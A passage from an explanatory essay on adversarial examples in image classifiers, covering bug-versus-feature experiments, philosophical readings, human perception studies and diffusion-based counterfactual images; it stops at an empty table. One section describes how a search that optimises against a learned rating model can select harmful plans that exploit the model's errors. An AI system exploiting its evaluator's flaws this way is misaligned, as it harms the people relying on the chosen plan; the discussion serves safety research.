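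Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature. They had argued that adversarial examples would remain even if the bugs were removed, and Nakkiran's experiments don't contradict that.

### How many flips are bugs?

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got similar results. On CIFAR-10, a new network trained on images with ordinary alterations scored 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. With Nakkiran's kind of alteration, the scores were 11.3% and 7.8%.

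They then estimated how common each kind is. For each network they attacked, they trained four more copies from different random starting weights and measured how far the altered picture moved the copies' average output. On their scale, 1 means that the output moved as far as it does between two ordinary pictures from the two classes, and 0 means that it didn't move. A flip that scores near 0 is a bug specific to the attacked network. The figures below are for a normally trained network on CIFAR-10.

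| Largest change allowed per pixel | Share of successful flips that score below 0.10 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

The faintest flips are mostly bugs, while the larger ones, which are still hard to see, almost all involve features that the copies share. Explaining a classifier by searching for the nearest picture with another label therefore finds the flip that is most likely to reflect an accident of that particular network and least likely to show what it has learned about the class.

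Crawford and colleagues give a second way to tell the two kinds apart. They altered both with the random crops, flips, rotations and colour shifts used in the network's training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their new label 95% of the time, while about 86% of the deliberately non-transferable ones went back to the original label. The two kinds also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours networks whose error hardly rises when their weights change slightly, cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the shared features were as easy to manipulate as before. Training on adversarial examples made those features about four times as hard to manipulate.

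All of this assumes that whatever the copies share is a feature of the data, but they also share a design and a training method, so they could share a mistake. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, checked for this by changing the training method. They built one set of pictures that carries only the features of a normal classifier and another that carries only those of a robust classifier, and trained networks on each in four ways. One used labels, and the other three had the network match two versions of a picture, fill in hidden patches, or remove added noise. They then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned and compared its accuracy with what the original pictures gave. On CIFAR-10, the robust features kept at least 79% of that accuracy under every method, while the non-robust ones fell to 31% under the worst. They conclude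 that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. Both sets of features came from networks trained with labels, which could favour that method, but the robust features still carried over well to the others.

Medical images provide similar evidence. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-target experiment on five sets of medical pictures. On tissue slides, the network that learned only from altered pictures scored 59%, where guessing would give 11%, though Goh's loophole may account for part of this. A normal network scored 89% on the same slides and a robust one 76%. When the test slides were degraded with blur, noise, compression and similar changes, the normal network fell to 25% and the robust one only to 46%. The fragile features therefore help on clean pictures from the same source but are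 of little use once the picture quality changes.

### Alien features or artefacts?

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner suggests that some of the patterns that predict the class in new photographs may be artefacts, which are by-products of how a system processes its input. Artefacts can still be informative, so a pattern's success on new photographs shows that it isn't noise, but not that it is a real property of the object that people miss.

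A lens flare is a familiar example. We can use it to work out where the light source is and how bright, but the scene contains no row of coloured discs. Buckner's more technical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. When we approximate a signal that jumps suddenly by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots next to the jump. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump, but no finite number removes it. We can use the overshoot to locate the jump accurately, but not to judge how high the signal goes. A network's processing might similarly interact with the fine grain of panda photographs to produce a pattern that reliably predicts "panda" but isn't a property of pandas.

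Buckner doesn't think we can dismiss a feature as an artefact just because people can't see it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks plain to us, and those contrasts are real. He proposes three ways to make progress. Researchers could classify the artefacts and trace each to the design choice that causes it, as they have done for the checkerboard patterns in some generated images. They could look for the same feature with very different methods, since an artefact of one method is unlikely to turn up in the others. And they could test whether acting on the feature changes anything else in the world.

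Results on the second test are mixed so far. Ilyas and colleagues found that the features turn up across different network designs, but Li and colleagues found that many are of little use under other ways of training. We would expect roughly this if some of the features were artefacts of training with labels. It isn't proof, because a real property could also be hard to learn without labels.

It matters less for the question about concepts than for science whether a faint texture is a true mark of gibbons or a by-product of the network. Either way, the texture isn't what people mean by "gibbon". Buckner goes further and says that there is usually no fact about what an adversarial image really shows, because it is artificial. That seems wrong for the altered panda, which began as a photograph of a panda and still looks like one.

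Another philosopher, Florian Boge, doubts that networks learn concepts at all. According to Freiesleben's summary of Boge's 2023 paper, networks develop "functional concept proxies", internal stand-ins that function as concepts in certain contexts but capture neither a concept's meaning nor its relations to other concepts. A proxy for "panda" could sort photographs correctly without any connection to bears, bamboo or being alive. On this view, an invisible flip is only a symptom of lacking the concept, and a classifier whose label never flipped wrongly would still have just a proxy, because sorting pictures doesn't test the missing relations. If concepts come in degrees, though, a proxy looks a lot like a partly learned concept, and the dispute is about how much of the rest is essential to having the concept. Boge agrees with Buckner that networks may also develop stand-ins for scientifically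 meaningful concepts that people don't yet have.

### The right features in the wrong order

Freiesleben thinks adversarial examples clearly show that models often fail to learn which features should take priority, and that they fail to learn which features play a causal role. On this view, neither failure is a complete lack of human concepts.

As an example of the first failure, suppose a model adds a shape reading to a texture reading and answers "panda" if the total is positive. For a panda photograph, both readings are +1. An attack leaves the shape alone and pushes the texture to −1.5, so the total falls to −0.5 and the label flips. A model with the same two features but three times the weight on shape would get 3 − 1.5 = +1.5 and still answer "panda".

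The second failure arises when someone manipulates a feature the model relies on, as the loan applicant did by claiming extra pets. A certain fine texture may be correlated with gibbons in photographs, but adding it to a picture of a panda doesn't make the animal a gibbon. Freiesleben points out that networks exploit any correlation, whether or not it reflects a cause. The correlation between the texture and gibbons holds until someone manipulates the texture, as an attack does.

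Nakkiran's version of the fixed-target experiment gives some direct evidence about which cue networks favor. The visible object and the faint pattern both predicted the training labels, but they indicated different answers on ordinary test pictures. With one type of attack, the new network classified 40.4% of test pictures by the visible object and 23.7% by the faint pattern. With another type, which limited the Euclidean distance, it classified 27.3% by the object and 33.2% by the pattern. So these networks learned both cues and didn't consistently favor either, whereas people would have gone by the object every time.

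The priorities also seem to depend on the model. In 2023, Google researchers reported that ViT-22B, a very large vision model, classified pictures by shape 87% of the time when shape and texture conflicted. The figure for people was 96%, and earlier networks were much further from it. But the textures in those pictures are visible, and a model can classify them mostly by shape and still change its label after a faint attack.

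A weakness of Freiesleben's reading is that it assumes the attack leaves the model's representation of shape intact. If the faint pattern also disturbs the units that measure shape, as in the eye-patch example, reordering the model's priorities would not restore the correct label. The label flips in either case, so the flip alone doesn't show whether those units were disturbed.

The success of transfer learning, the reuse of a trained network for a new task, had already suggested that networks learn general features. The results of Li and colleagues suggest which features those might be. The features that survive a change of training method are mostly robust, and people can recognise edges, colours and parts of objects in pictures of them. Pictures of the non-robust features look like noise. This strengthens the case that networks learn some features that people also use, but the evidence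 is indirect because Li and colleagues varied the training method, not the task.

### Three conclusions, and how to tell them apart

An invisible flip is compatible with at least three conclusions about the model:

- It has no human concept of the class, and relies entirely on cues that people don't use.
- It has the human concept, at least in part, but mixes it with other cues that can outvote it.
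- It relies on the same features as people, but its decision boundary is in the wrong place, so that some pictures fall on the wrong side.

They make different predictions about what else we should see.

| Test | No human concept | Concept mixed with other cues | Misplaced boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the altered picture to separately trained copies | Many copies flip too | Many copies flip too | Most copies keep the original label |
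| Train a new model on altered pictures under their target labels | It learns to label ordinary pictures | It learns to label ordinary pictures | It learns nothing useful |
| Remove the faint cues and keep the visible object | Accuracy falls to about chance | Accuracy falls somewhat | Accuracy hardly changes |
| Retrain with more data and cleaner labels | Flips remain | Flips remain | Flips become rarer |

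Most published experiments are of the first two types, which can identify a misplaced boundary but can't separate the other two conclusions. The third test would separate them, but it is hard to run on an existing model because pictures without their faint cues are themselves unusual. Researchers usually train a new, robust model instead. Mouton and colleagues found that such models are 2 to 12 percentage points less accurate on clean medical pictures. The visible features are therefore enough to reach most of the original accuracy, but this doesn't show that the original model was using them.

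For ordinary image classifiers, I think the second conclusion has the most support and the third explains many of the faintest flips. The first is hard to reconcile with Nakkiran's results. When the faint patterns were useless, his new network followed the visible object (under its shifted name) on 75.9% of test pictures, so normal training does pick up features that people can see. But these may not be the features people use. A model could rely on a coarse texture that survives small changes but that no person would go by.

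The second and third conclusions aren't sharply distinct either. Crawford and colleagues expect bugs and useful features to form a continuum, and cite evidence that networks build robust features out of many non-robust ones. If so, a model's measure of shape may consist partly of the same fragile patterns an attack exploits.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that the boundary is misplaced on a much larger scale. They generated many pictures by adjusting random noise until a CIFAR-10 network was more than 90% confident of a class, then estimated how many independent directions the pictures varied in. The estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a normal network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. If the region that the network classifies as "cat" extends in nearly every direction,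 any picture of a dog is likely to be close to it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller regions, as this explanation predicts, but even the best network's pictures varied in about 250 directions.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap between the network and people, because it compares everything the network classifies as a cat with natural photographs alone, and people also recognise cats in sketches and noisy pictures. But most of the pictures that Salvatore and colleagues generated look like plain noise, and nobody would call those cats. This shows that the network classifies far too many images as cats, but not what it uses to classify a real one.

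### What happens when a search relies on the model's judgement

Some people who work on AI safety see adversarial examples as a warning about using models to make more serious judgements. Suppose a developer trains a model to rate how good a plan is, and another program searches for the plan with the highest rating. If one plan in a million is harmful but wrongly gets a top rating, someone who checks a thousand ordinary plans will probably miss the problem. A search through a billion plans will come across about a thousand of these errors. The search keeps whichever plan scores highest, so even without an attacker it may well choose one of them over a good plan.

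*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer et al., 2018) shows that random testing can miss such errors. In its toy experiment, a network had to tell apart points on two concentric, high-dimensional spheres, one slightly larger than the other. After training on a million points, it made no mistakes on ten million random test points. But its boundary was wrong along most axes, so a search could find points on the spheres that it misclassified.

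Salvatore and colleagues draw a similar lesson. They call adversarial examples a warm-up problem for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend. They suspect that good behaviour on all possible inputs may be even harder to achieve than reliable vision.

Training on adversarial examples, the usual remedy for image classifiers, is harder to apply to plans. It requires a list of the alterations to guard against and the correct label for each altered input. Researchers can usually assume that a nearly identical photograph shows the same thing, but changing one digit in a drug dose may turn a good plan into a fatal one. Asking people to rate every altered plan would be slow, and people may also make consistent mistakes that a search could exploit.

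Today's systems learn complicated things without anyone spelling them out, which gives some reason for hope. Image generators, for example, produce faces with nostrils although no programmer told them to. But generating typical faces doesn't involve searching for extreme cases. If we asked a generator only for outputs that a second model rates as one in a billion, we would be searching again, with the same risk of finding the second model's mistakes.

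The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, is a deeper reason for optimism. Under this hypothesis, the structure of the world makes certain summaries useful. Trees, for example, share so many properties that almost any system that learns to predict its surroundings will end up with something like the concept of a tree. If the hypothesis is right, capable models should converge on many human concepts, and adversarial examples would mostly be flaws that better training can fix. ViT-22B's preference for shape is consistent with this, but scale may not be the cause, because its developers changed more than its size.

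The findings of Ilyas and colleagues are some evidence against the hypothesis, because separately trained networks do converge, but partly on features that people don't use. Freiesleben speculates that most concepts useful purely for prediction are ones humans don't have. A defender of the hypothesis could answer that labelling small photographs is too narrow a task to push a model towards human concepts, and that richer tasks would. The results of Li and colleagues give this some support, since the features that persisted after a change of training method were the ones people can recognise.

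Even if the hypothesis is true, it counters only part of the safety argument. It gives a reason to reject the first of the three conclusions, that the model has no human concept. But a search is dangerous even if only the third is true, because a model can have the right concept and still put the concept's boundary in the wrong place for a few inputs in a billion.

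## Do people see any trace of the model's new class?

A person's label records only the class they think fits best. People who call both the original and the altered photograph "panda" might still find the altered one very slightly more gibbon-like. If a person's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon" at zero on some internal scale, the faint pattern that flips the model's label might move them from −50 to −49.9, or not at all, and they would answer "panda" either way.

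If people don't respond to the pattern, or respond in a way unrelated to the target class, the model is sorting pictures by something that plays no part in human recognition. If people also lean towards the target class, the model's category differs from the human one at least partly in degree, because the model gives far too much weight to evidence that people nearly ignore. This tendency is hard to measure because the panda is so obvious that it determines people's answers to almost any question about the picture. Researchers have therefore looked for conditions in which the original object has less influence on the answer.

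### A glimpse of a cat

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) limited how long people could look at each picture. They used three pairs of familiar classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. To alter a photograph of a cat, they searched for a pattern that made ten ImageNet networks all classify it as a dog. A pattern that fools many networks is more likely to fool another one, and they hoped that this would extend to the brain. They also put a layer in front of each network that blurred the picture more towards its edges, as the eye does, so that the search couldn't use detail that viewers would miss. Viewers could see the pattern, but it didn't hide the cat. It changed each pixel by at most 32 steps out of 255, compared with about one step for the panda.

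Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of high-contrast noise that interrupted further processing. They then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". People make some mistakes under these conditions even with clean photographs, so a small influence could show up in their answers.

Any added pattern makes a picture harder to recognise, so Elsayed and colleagues also added each pattern upside down for comparison. The flipped pattern is just as strong but no longer lines up with the picture, and it hardly affected networks. People made more mistakes with the upright pattern for all three pairs. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) estimated from the same data that the upright pattern raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points more than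 the flipped one did.

Another condition tested more directly whether errors moved towards the target class. For example, viewers saw an airplane altered towards "dog" and had to call it a cat or a dog. Both answers are wrong, so if the alteration had only spoiled the picture, viewers would have had no reason to prefer either. People chose the target class more than half the time for all three pairs, most often for spiders and snakes. This preference was reliable when they answered quickly but not when they took longer.

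### What brief viewing allows us to conclude

These results are good evidence that the early stages of human vision respond to some of the same patterns as the networks. They don't show that anyone would call the altered cat a dog if they had time to look properly. Elsayed and colleagues say that people with no time limit generally still see the altered pictures as their original class, though their only survey on this had 13 participants.

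They offer two explanations for why a longer look helps, but the experiment can't distinguish between them. The brain's many connections from later stages of visual processing back to earlier ones might make people robust. These connections need time to act, and the networks lacked them. Alternatively, different adversarial examples might fool people even with unlimited time, but a search on networks without such connections wouldn't find them.

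People also make errors under time pressure for ordinary reasons. *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* found that people trade accuracy for speed on pictures with altered colour, blur or noise. Veerabadran and colleagues also raise the possibility that the upright pattern covers the parts of a cat that distinguish it from a dog, while the flipped one leaves them visible. When they ran the cat and dog test online with 50 people and no time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with the upright pattern and 8.9% with the flipped one. They accept that covered details may account for some of the original effect. This objection applies much less to the airplane condition, because hiding part of an airplane doesn't make it look more like a dog than a cat.

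### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone gave people as much time as they liked but asked a different question. They told participants that a machine had given some pictures surprising labels, and asked them to guess the labels. Five of their eight experiments used abstract patterns or coloured noise, which have no original class. The other three used altered digits, photographs and computer-drawn objects, which are closer to the panda case.

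They mostly reported the share of participants who beat chance. Dujmović and colleagues used the same data to calculate the share of pictures on which the average participant agreed with the machine. The table gives both measures.

| Pictures | Choices offered | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
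| Abstract patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Abstract patterns, "What is this?" | 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Coloured noise | 8 pictures to match to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | The 9 other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered corner | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
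| Altered 3D objects | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most when there are 48 labels. A participant who guesses blindly on 48 pictures matches the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those who had exactly one. The binomial formula gives the result for people wearing blindfolds:

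P(exactly 1 match) = 48 · (1/48) · (47/48)⁴⁷ ≈ 37%

P(2 or more matches) ≈ 26%

Nearly half of a group guessing at random would count as agreeing with the machine (half of 37%, plus 26%, is about 45%). The experiments found 88% and 90%, which are far higher, so the agreement is real. But someone can count as agreeing while choosing a different label from the machine's for 46 of the 48 pictures, and none of the 335 participants in these two experiments matched the machine on half the pictures or more.

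Firestone reviewed the critique by Dujmović and colleagues, and the journal published his comments alongside it. He defends the original measure by comparing it to a test of a diet. If 95% of dieters lose weight, the diet isn't completely useless, even if most of them lose only a pound. He and Zhou were answering an earlier claim that the patterns were "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", and either measure is enough to refute that. To compare the model's categories with human ones, however, we also need to know how much people agree with the model, and the average is the better guide to that.

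In the test with digits, participants saw, for example, a 4 that the network had labelled "7", and had to choose a digit other than 4. Almost nine in ten participants agreed with the network more often than chance, but the average participant agreed on only 16% of the pictures. A slight tendency to choose the network's label can put nearly everybody above chance if each person answers enough questions.

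Agreement on the photographs was much higher, but the altered corner sometimes looked like a tiny picture of the target class, and participants also saw five example photographs for each label. Someone who notices something like a milk can in the corner of a subway train photograph can guess the machine's answer without seeing any resemblance between the train and a milk can.

### How the choice of pictures and labels changes the result

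Agreement on ten of the abstract patterns fell almost to chance when the wrong labels also fitted a pattern's colours and curves. Dujmović and colleagues varied the pictures in four more experiments.

In one experiment, 100 people looked at five patterns for each of ten classes and picked those most and least like the class. New participants then chose among four labels for the selected patterns, so guessing would match the network's label 25% of the time. They matched it well above that rate for the most typical patterns and below it for the least typical, though the network was more than 99% confident about both sets. If the network had learned to represent these classes as people do, replacing one of its confident examples with another should have made little difference to how often people agreed with it.

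Patterns designed to fool digit classifiers reduced agreement from 26% to about 10%, the level expected from guessing. In another experiment, people chose which of three newly generated, noise-like pictures best matched a class. Agreement was at chance overall, and no picture did significantly better.

The last experiment tested whether patterns that fool many networks also influence people, as the ten-network search had hoped they would. It used 20 patterns that ten networks labelled confidently and nearly always the same way. Two randomly chosen networks agreed on a label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the wrong labels shared visible features with the pattern.

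Firestone objects to how the labels and patterns were selected. If researchers choose wrong labels because they look right to human eyes, other humans will choose them too. Picking out the least recognisable patterns shows that some are unrecognisable, which he and Zhou had already said, but not that most are. These are fair objections to treating the low figures as typical. But random alternatives make the machine's label look better than it is. The agreement rate depends on the alternatives as well as the picture, so neither the low figures nor those from random alternatives measure human and machine agreement in general.

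He accepts that agreement was at chance for the newly generated noise, but suspects that the limits of human eyesight are responsible. He and Zhou likewise doubt that people could see a gibbon in the panda, even in a forced choice, because the eye can't resolve the pattern. If they are right, people's failure to lean towards "gibbon" is little evidence about their concept of a gibbon. Dujmović and colleagues reply that other attacks use changes anyone can see, such as a different colour or pose. Elsayed and colleagues also note that people find no meaningful structure in the panda pattern when it is magnified. Eyesight is probably part of the explanation, but it can't account for all the disagreement.

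The wording of the question seems to matter less than the list of answers, at least for the abstract patterns. Asking people "What is this?" instead of asking what the machine had said changed the average agreement only from 10.1% to 10.0%. But both versions made people pick one of the 48 labels, so neither shows what they would have said without a list.

Asking people for a label can also miss similarities between them and the model that a less direct test may find. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, argue from experiments with adversarial speech that people may have perceptual knowledge they can't report when asked directly, while researchers can read a machine's answer from its output.

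### Two versions of the same photograph

Veerabadran and colleagues designed such a test for images. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked a question such as which one looked more cat-like. Both versions show the same object, so recognizing it doesn't help people choose between them. The largest change to a pixel was 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps, all below the 32 used in the brief showings.

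They ran three versions of the test, with about 390 people in each:

- Both pictures showed a cat, for example, with one altered to look more like a cat to the networks and the other less. People chose the one the networks preferred 3 to 5 percentage points more often than the 50% expected from guessing.
- One picture was altered towards a class that it didn't show, and the other had the mirror image of the same pattern. The lean was 5 to 7 points.
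- The pictures were altered towards two different classes, neither of which they showed. The lean was again 5 to 7 points.

The third version is the most convincing. In the first, people might simply have preferred the sharper picture, and in the second they might have picked the more distorted one (though a control experiment suggested otherwise). In the third, the researchers asked about both target classes. People's choices between the same two pictures changed with the question, which a general preference for sharpness or distortion can't explain.

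The effect was reliable even when no pixel changed by more than two steps. With that limit, people in the third version chose the predicted picture on 52% of trials. This was a small effect, with a Cohen's d (the average lean divided by the spread between participants) of 0.18. A network that was not used to make the patterns chose the predicted picture 85.3% of the time. If the pattern decides the answer on some trials and the chooser guesses on the rest, these scores would mean that the pattern decided 4% of trials for people and about 71% for the network, a very large difference on this measure, but one of degree.

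Participants were generally unaware that the alterations influenced their choices. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) write in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that people typically felt their choice was arbitrary and could still see the original object clearly. When asked to label single altered pictures, people made few errors, even at 16 steps.

It isn't clear which features make people lean towards the target class. People might respond weakly to the same fine patterns that networks use, or the alterations might contain faint pieces of ordinary shapes. Veerabadran and colleagues found some support for the second explanation by comparing two kinds of network. Convolutional networks analyse an image starting from small neighbourhoods, whereas self-attention networks can relate distant parts of it directly. People judged alterations from the self-attention networks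 to be more like the target class (d = 0.91). Those alterations also contained more edges, and people tended to prefer the picture whose alteration had more edges. That correlation was weak (0.16), so edges probably aren't the whole explanation.

### Has anyone repeated the result?

The two main studies of people's tendency to favor the model's new class share several researchers, and the 2023 paper's first experiment reuses the 2018 data, so they aren't independent confirmations. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the side-by-side tests in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent human study, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), is about robust classifiers.

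An earlier independent experiment, reported in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023), showed people single pictures for 200 milliseconds and offered nine labels. Alterations made with an ordinary network didn't move people towards the target class, but those made with robust networks often did. This doesn't necessarily contradict the side-by-side results. With one picture and nine labels, people can base nearly every answer on the original object, so a lean of a few percentage points towards the target class could easily go unnoticed.

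Gaziv and colleagues also found that viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference to how much the robust networks' alterations disrupted people's answers. Together with the side-by-side results, this suggests that the alterations can influence people even when they have more than a very brief glimpse. It may matter more whether people can answer the question by recognizing the original object.

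### Leaning, guessing and seeing

Reports that people "see what the machine sees" often conflate three different findings. One is a bias in a forced choice. For example, people asked which of two versions of an omelette picture is more cat-like might choose the one that Veerabadran and colleagues altered towards "cat" slightly more often. This would show that the alteration affects them in the direction the model predicts, but they would still label the picture "omelette".

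People can correctly guess that a machine called a picture a cat without seeing a cat in it themselves. Their success shows that the machine's mistake was partly predictable. Zhou and Firestone think it unlikely that their participants truly recognised most of the pictures. They compare the patterns to a snakeskin shoe, which looks like a snake in some ways but does not appear to be one.

A person has seen the target class only if they look at the omelette and report a cat. A test for this should show one picture for long enough, not mention a machine, and let people name the object freely or answer "none of these". *SCOOTER* (2025) tested six attacks with 346 people and found that none produced imperceptible changes. Because a person can notice a strange tint and still see the original object, this result doesn't show that people saw the target class.

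People sometimes see the target class after changes that researchers usually assume are harmless. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks on a set of classifiers that view an image at several resolutions. The attacks changed no pixel by more than 8 steps out of 255, a common limit in robustness tests. Yet observers overwhelmingly labelled one altered house "road", as the model did, and consistently took an altered picture of the sea for a mountain. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens. But when people's label changes along with the model's, a benchmark that counts the new label as an error penalises the model for agreeing with them.

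## Do realistic counterfactual images show what the classifier learned?

Several groups have built programs that flip a classifier's label by visibly changing a photograph, for example by giving a cheetah a leopard's coat. Even if the classifier then labels the image "leopard" and people agree, this does not show that the classifier recognises leopards by their coats. The coat could have come from the image generator that these programs use to keep the picture natural, or from the second classifier that some of them also use.

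Researchers call such an image a visual counterfactual explanation because it is meant to show people what the classifier responds to. The image generator acts as a generative prior, steering the search towards images like those it was trained on. To learn about the classifier from the image, we need to know what the classifier contributed and what the generator contributed.

### Adding noise and removing it

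A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, used one that had trained on ImageNet photographs without their labels. The training program mixes each photograph x₀ with random noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here t counts the steps, and aₜ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, when only noise is left. A network learns to estimate ε from the noisy picture. To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step.

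A counterfactual image starts from a real photograph instead:

1. Add noise to the photograph up to the halfway point (step 100 of 200), so that its rough layout survives but its details don't.
2. Use the diffusion model to estimate a slightly cleaner picture.
3. Shift this estimate in the direction that raises the classifier's probability for the target class, and also back towards the original photograph.
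4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no noise is left.

The shift in step 3 comes from a rule of probability. The program wants a picture that is both a plausible next step for the diffusion model and likely to belong to the target class y according to the classifier. Multiplying the two probabilities gives each candidate a score. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the classifier's contribution to the shift is the gradient of log p(y). With the pull towards the original added, the new estimate is

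μ′ = μ + Σ · ‖μ‖ · (0.1 · g − 0.15 · h)

where μ is the diffusion model's own estimate and ‖μ‖ is its length, Σ is the model's uncertainty about each pixel, g is the classifier's gradient, and h is the gradient of the distance from the original. The program scales g and h to length 1, which lets the same two weights work for different photographs and classifiers.

In this basic version, all the information about the target class comes from the classifier under test, because the diffusion model was trained without labels. But the diffusion model did learn what animals look like, so if the classifier's gradient slightly darkens some patches of fur, the diffusion model may turn them into a leopard's rosettes. The finished picture won't show how much of the pattern came from the classifier.

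### Why the classifier gets a predicted clean image

Most classifiers learn from clean photographs, so their output for a half-noisy picture means very little, and neither does their gradient. The program therefore solves the noise equation for the clean picture, using the network's estimate ε̂ of the noise:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂) / √aₜ

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.6, aₜ is 0.64 and the noise is −0.5. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18. If the network estimates the noise as −0.4, the predicted clean value is (0.18 + 0.24) / 0.8 = 0.525, which is much closer to the original 0.6. The classifier receives the predicted clean picture, and the program calculates how changes to the noisy pixels would affect the classifier's output.

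Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, measured the effect of leaving this step out. The share of pictures that reached the target class fell from 95% to 37% for ConvNeXt-L and from 90% to 35% for Swin-L, two of the most accurate classifiers in their study. The share didn't change for two classifiers trained on noisy pictures. A counterfactual can therefore fail just because the classifier can't handle noise.

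### Borrowing a robust classifier's gradient

Even with predicted clean images, a normal classifier's gradient hardly altered the photographs. When Augustin and colleagues used the classifier Swin-TF to turn a ladybug into a weevil, the classifier's confidence in "weevil" reached 0.99, but the picture showed no meaningful change. They attribute this to gradients that are noisy and have little to do with visible features. Many faint changes probably flip the label long before any part of the insect looks different, as in the linear example of the panda. The pull towards the original then discourages larger changes.

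A robust classifier has gradients that produce visible features of the target class. But robust classifiers are less accurate, and Augustin and colleagues wanted to explain the accurate ones. They therefore combined the two gradients by a method they call cone projection. Let v be the gradient of the classifier under test and w the gradient of a robust classifier. All directions within 30° of v form a cone. If w lies inside the cone, the program follows w. If not, it follows the direction in the cone that is closest to w:

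u = cos 30° · v̂ + sin 30° · ŵ⊥ ≈ 0.87 v̂ + 0.5 ŵ⊥

Here v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and ŵ⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to v, also scaled to length 1. Since u is only 30° from v, a small step along u still raises the tested classifier's score.

The second term raises the robust classifier's score, but a small step at right angles to v has almost no effect on the tested classifier's score. If the first term is faint noise, a viewer may notice only the second and take it for the reason the label changed. Both gradients change from one step to the next, so the two contributions may not stay this separate over a hundred steps. But nothing in the method ensures that the visible part is relevant to the tested classifier.

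Augustin and colleagues tried angles from 1° to 50°. At 15° or less, the pictures often lacked features of the target class, while at 30° or more they all had them. They chose 30° to stay as close as possible to the tested classifier. This is a sensible compromise, but it means they increased the helper's influence until the pictures looked right.

There is some evidence that the tested classifier affects the pictures. When the target was "granny smith", a kind of apple, pictures made with the robust classifier alone contained lettering. The lettering wasn't visible in the pictures for ConvNeXt and Swin-TF, although those were made with the same robust classifier as a helper. Replacing the helper with another robust classifier changed the results only about as much as rerunning the program with different random noise. However, all the helpers had similar robust training, so they could have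 influenced the pictures in the same way.

Augustin and colleagues also asked 20 machine learning researchers to rate pictures from their method and two earlier ones. The raters found meaningful features of the target class in 62.0% of the new method's pictures, compared with 48.4% and 38.7% for the others. But these pictures explained the robust classifier itself, without cone projection, so the ratings don't measure the effect of borrowed gradients. The method with the fewest meaningful pictures also had the highest share rated realistic (52.2%, compared with 34.7% for the new method). In one of its most realistic pictures, the method was supposed to turn a siamang, a kind of gibbon, into a gorilla, but it left the siamang unchanged.

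### Counting the pictures that change class

Hand-picked examples make any of these methods look good, so Väth and colleagues generated 92,400 counterfactual images and measured the results. They started with 50 ImageNet validation photographs from each of six classes: cheetah, Chesapeake Bay retriever, mashed potato, coral reef, alp and burrito. The 11 target classes were leopard, tiger, golden retriever, labrador retriever, guacamole, carbonara, alp, cliff, volcano, pizza and burrito. Their main results use one closely related target for each original class, such as leopard for cheetah and carbonara for mashed potato.

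The method was run on seven classifiers. Six were trained networks, including a robust ResNet-50 that also served as the helper in cone projection. The seventh was a control, an untrained AlexNet with random weights.

Their two main measures are simple averages over a set X of original photographs. If c(x) is the counterfactual image made from x, f is the tested classifier and y is the target class, then

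target accuracy = (1/|X|) · Σ 1[f(c(x)) = y]

oracle target accuracy = (1/|X|) · Σ 1[o(c(x)) = y]

The bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The letter o is an oracle classifier, a separate classifier that replaces people in judging whether the picture has really changed class. All the trained networks except SimCLR also acted as oracles for the others. A picture that changes f's classification but not o's is probably an adversarial example. The second measure also includes pictures that f itself doesn't assign to the target class.

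The table gives both measures with and without cone projection. The ranges cover the different trained oracles.

| Tested classifier | ImageNet accuracy | Target accuracy | Oracle target accuracy | Target accuracy without cone | Oracle target accuracy without cone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
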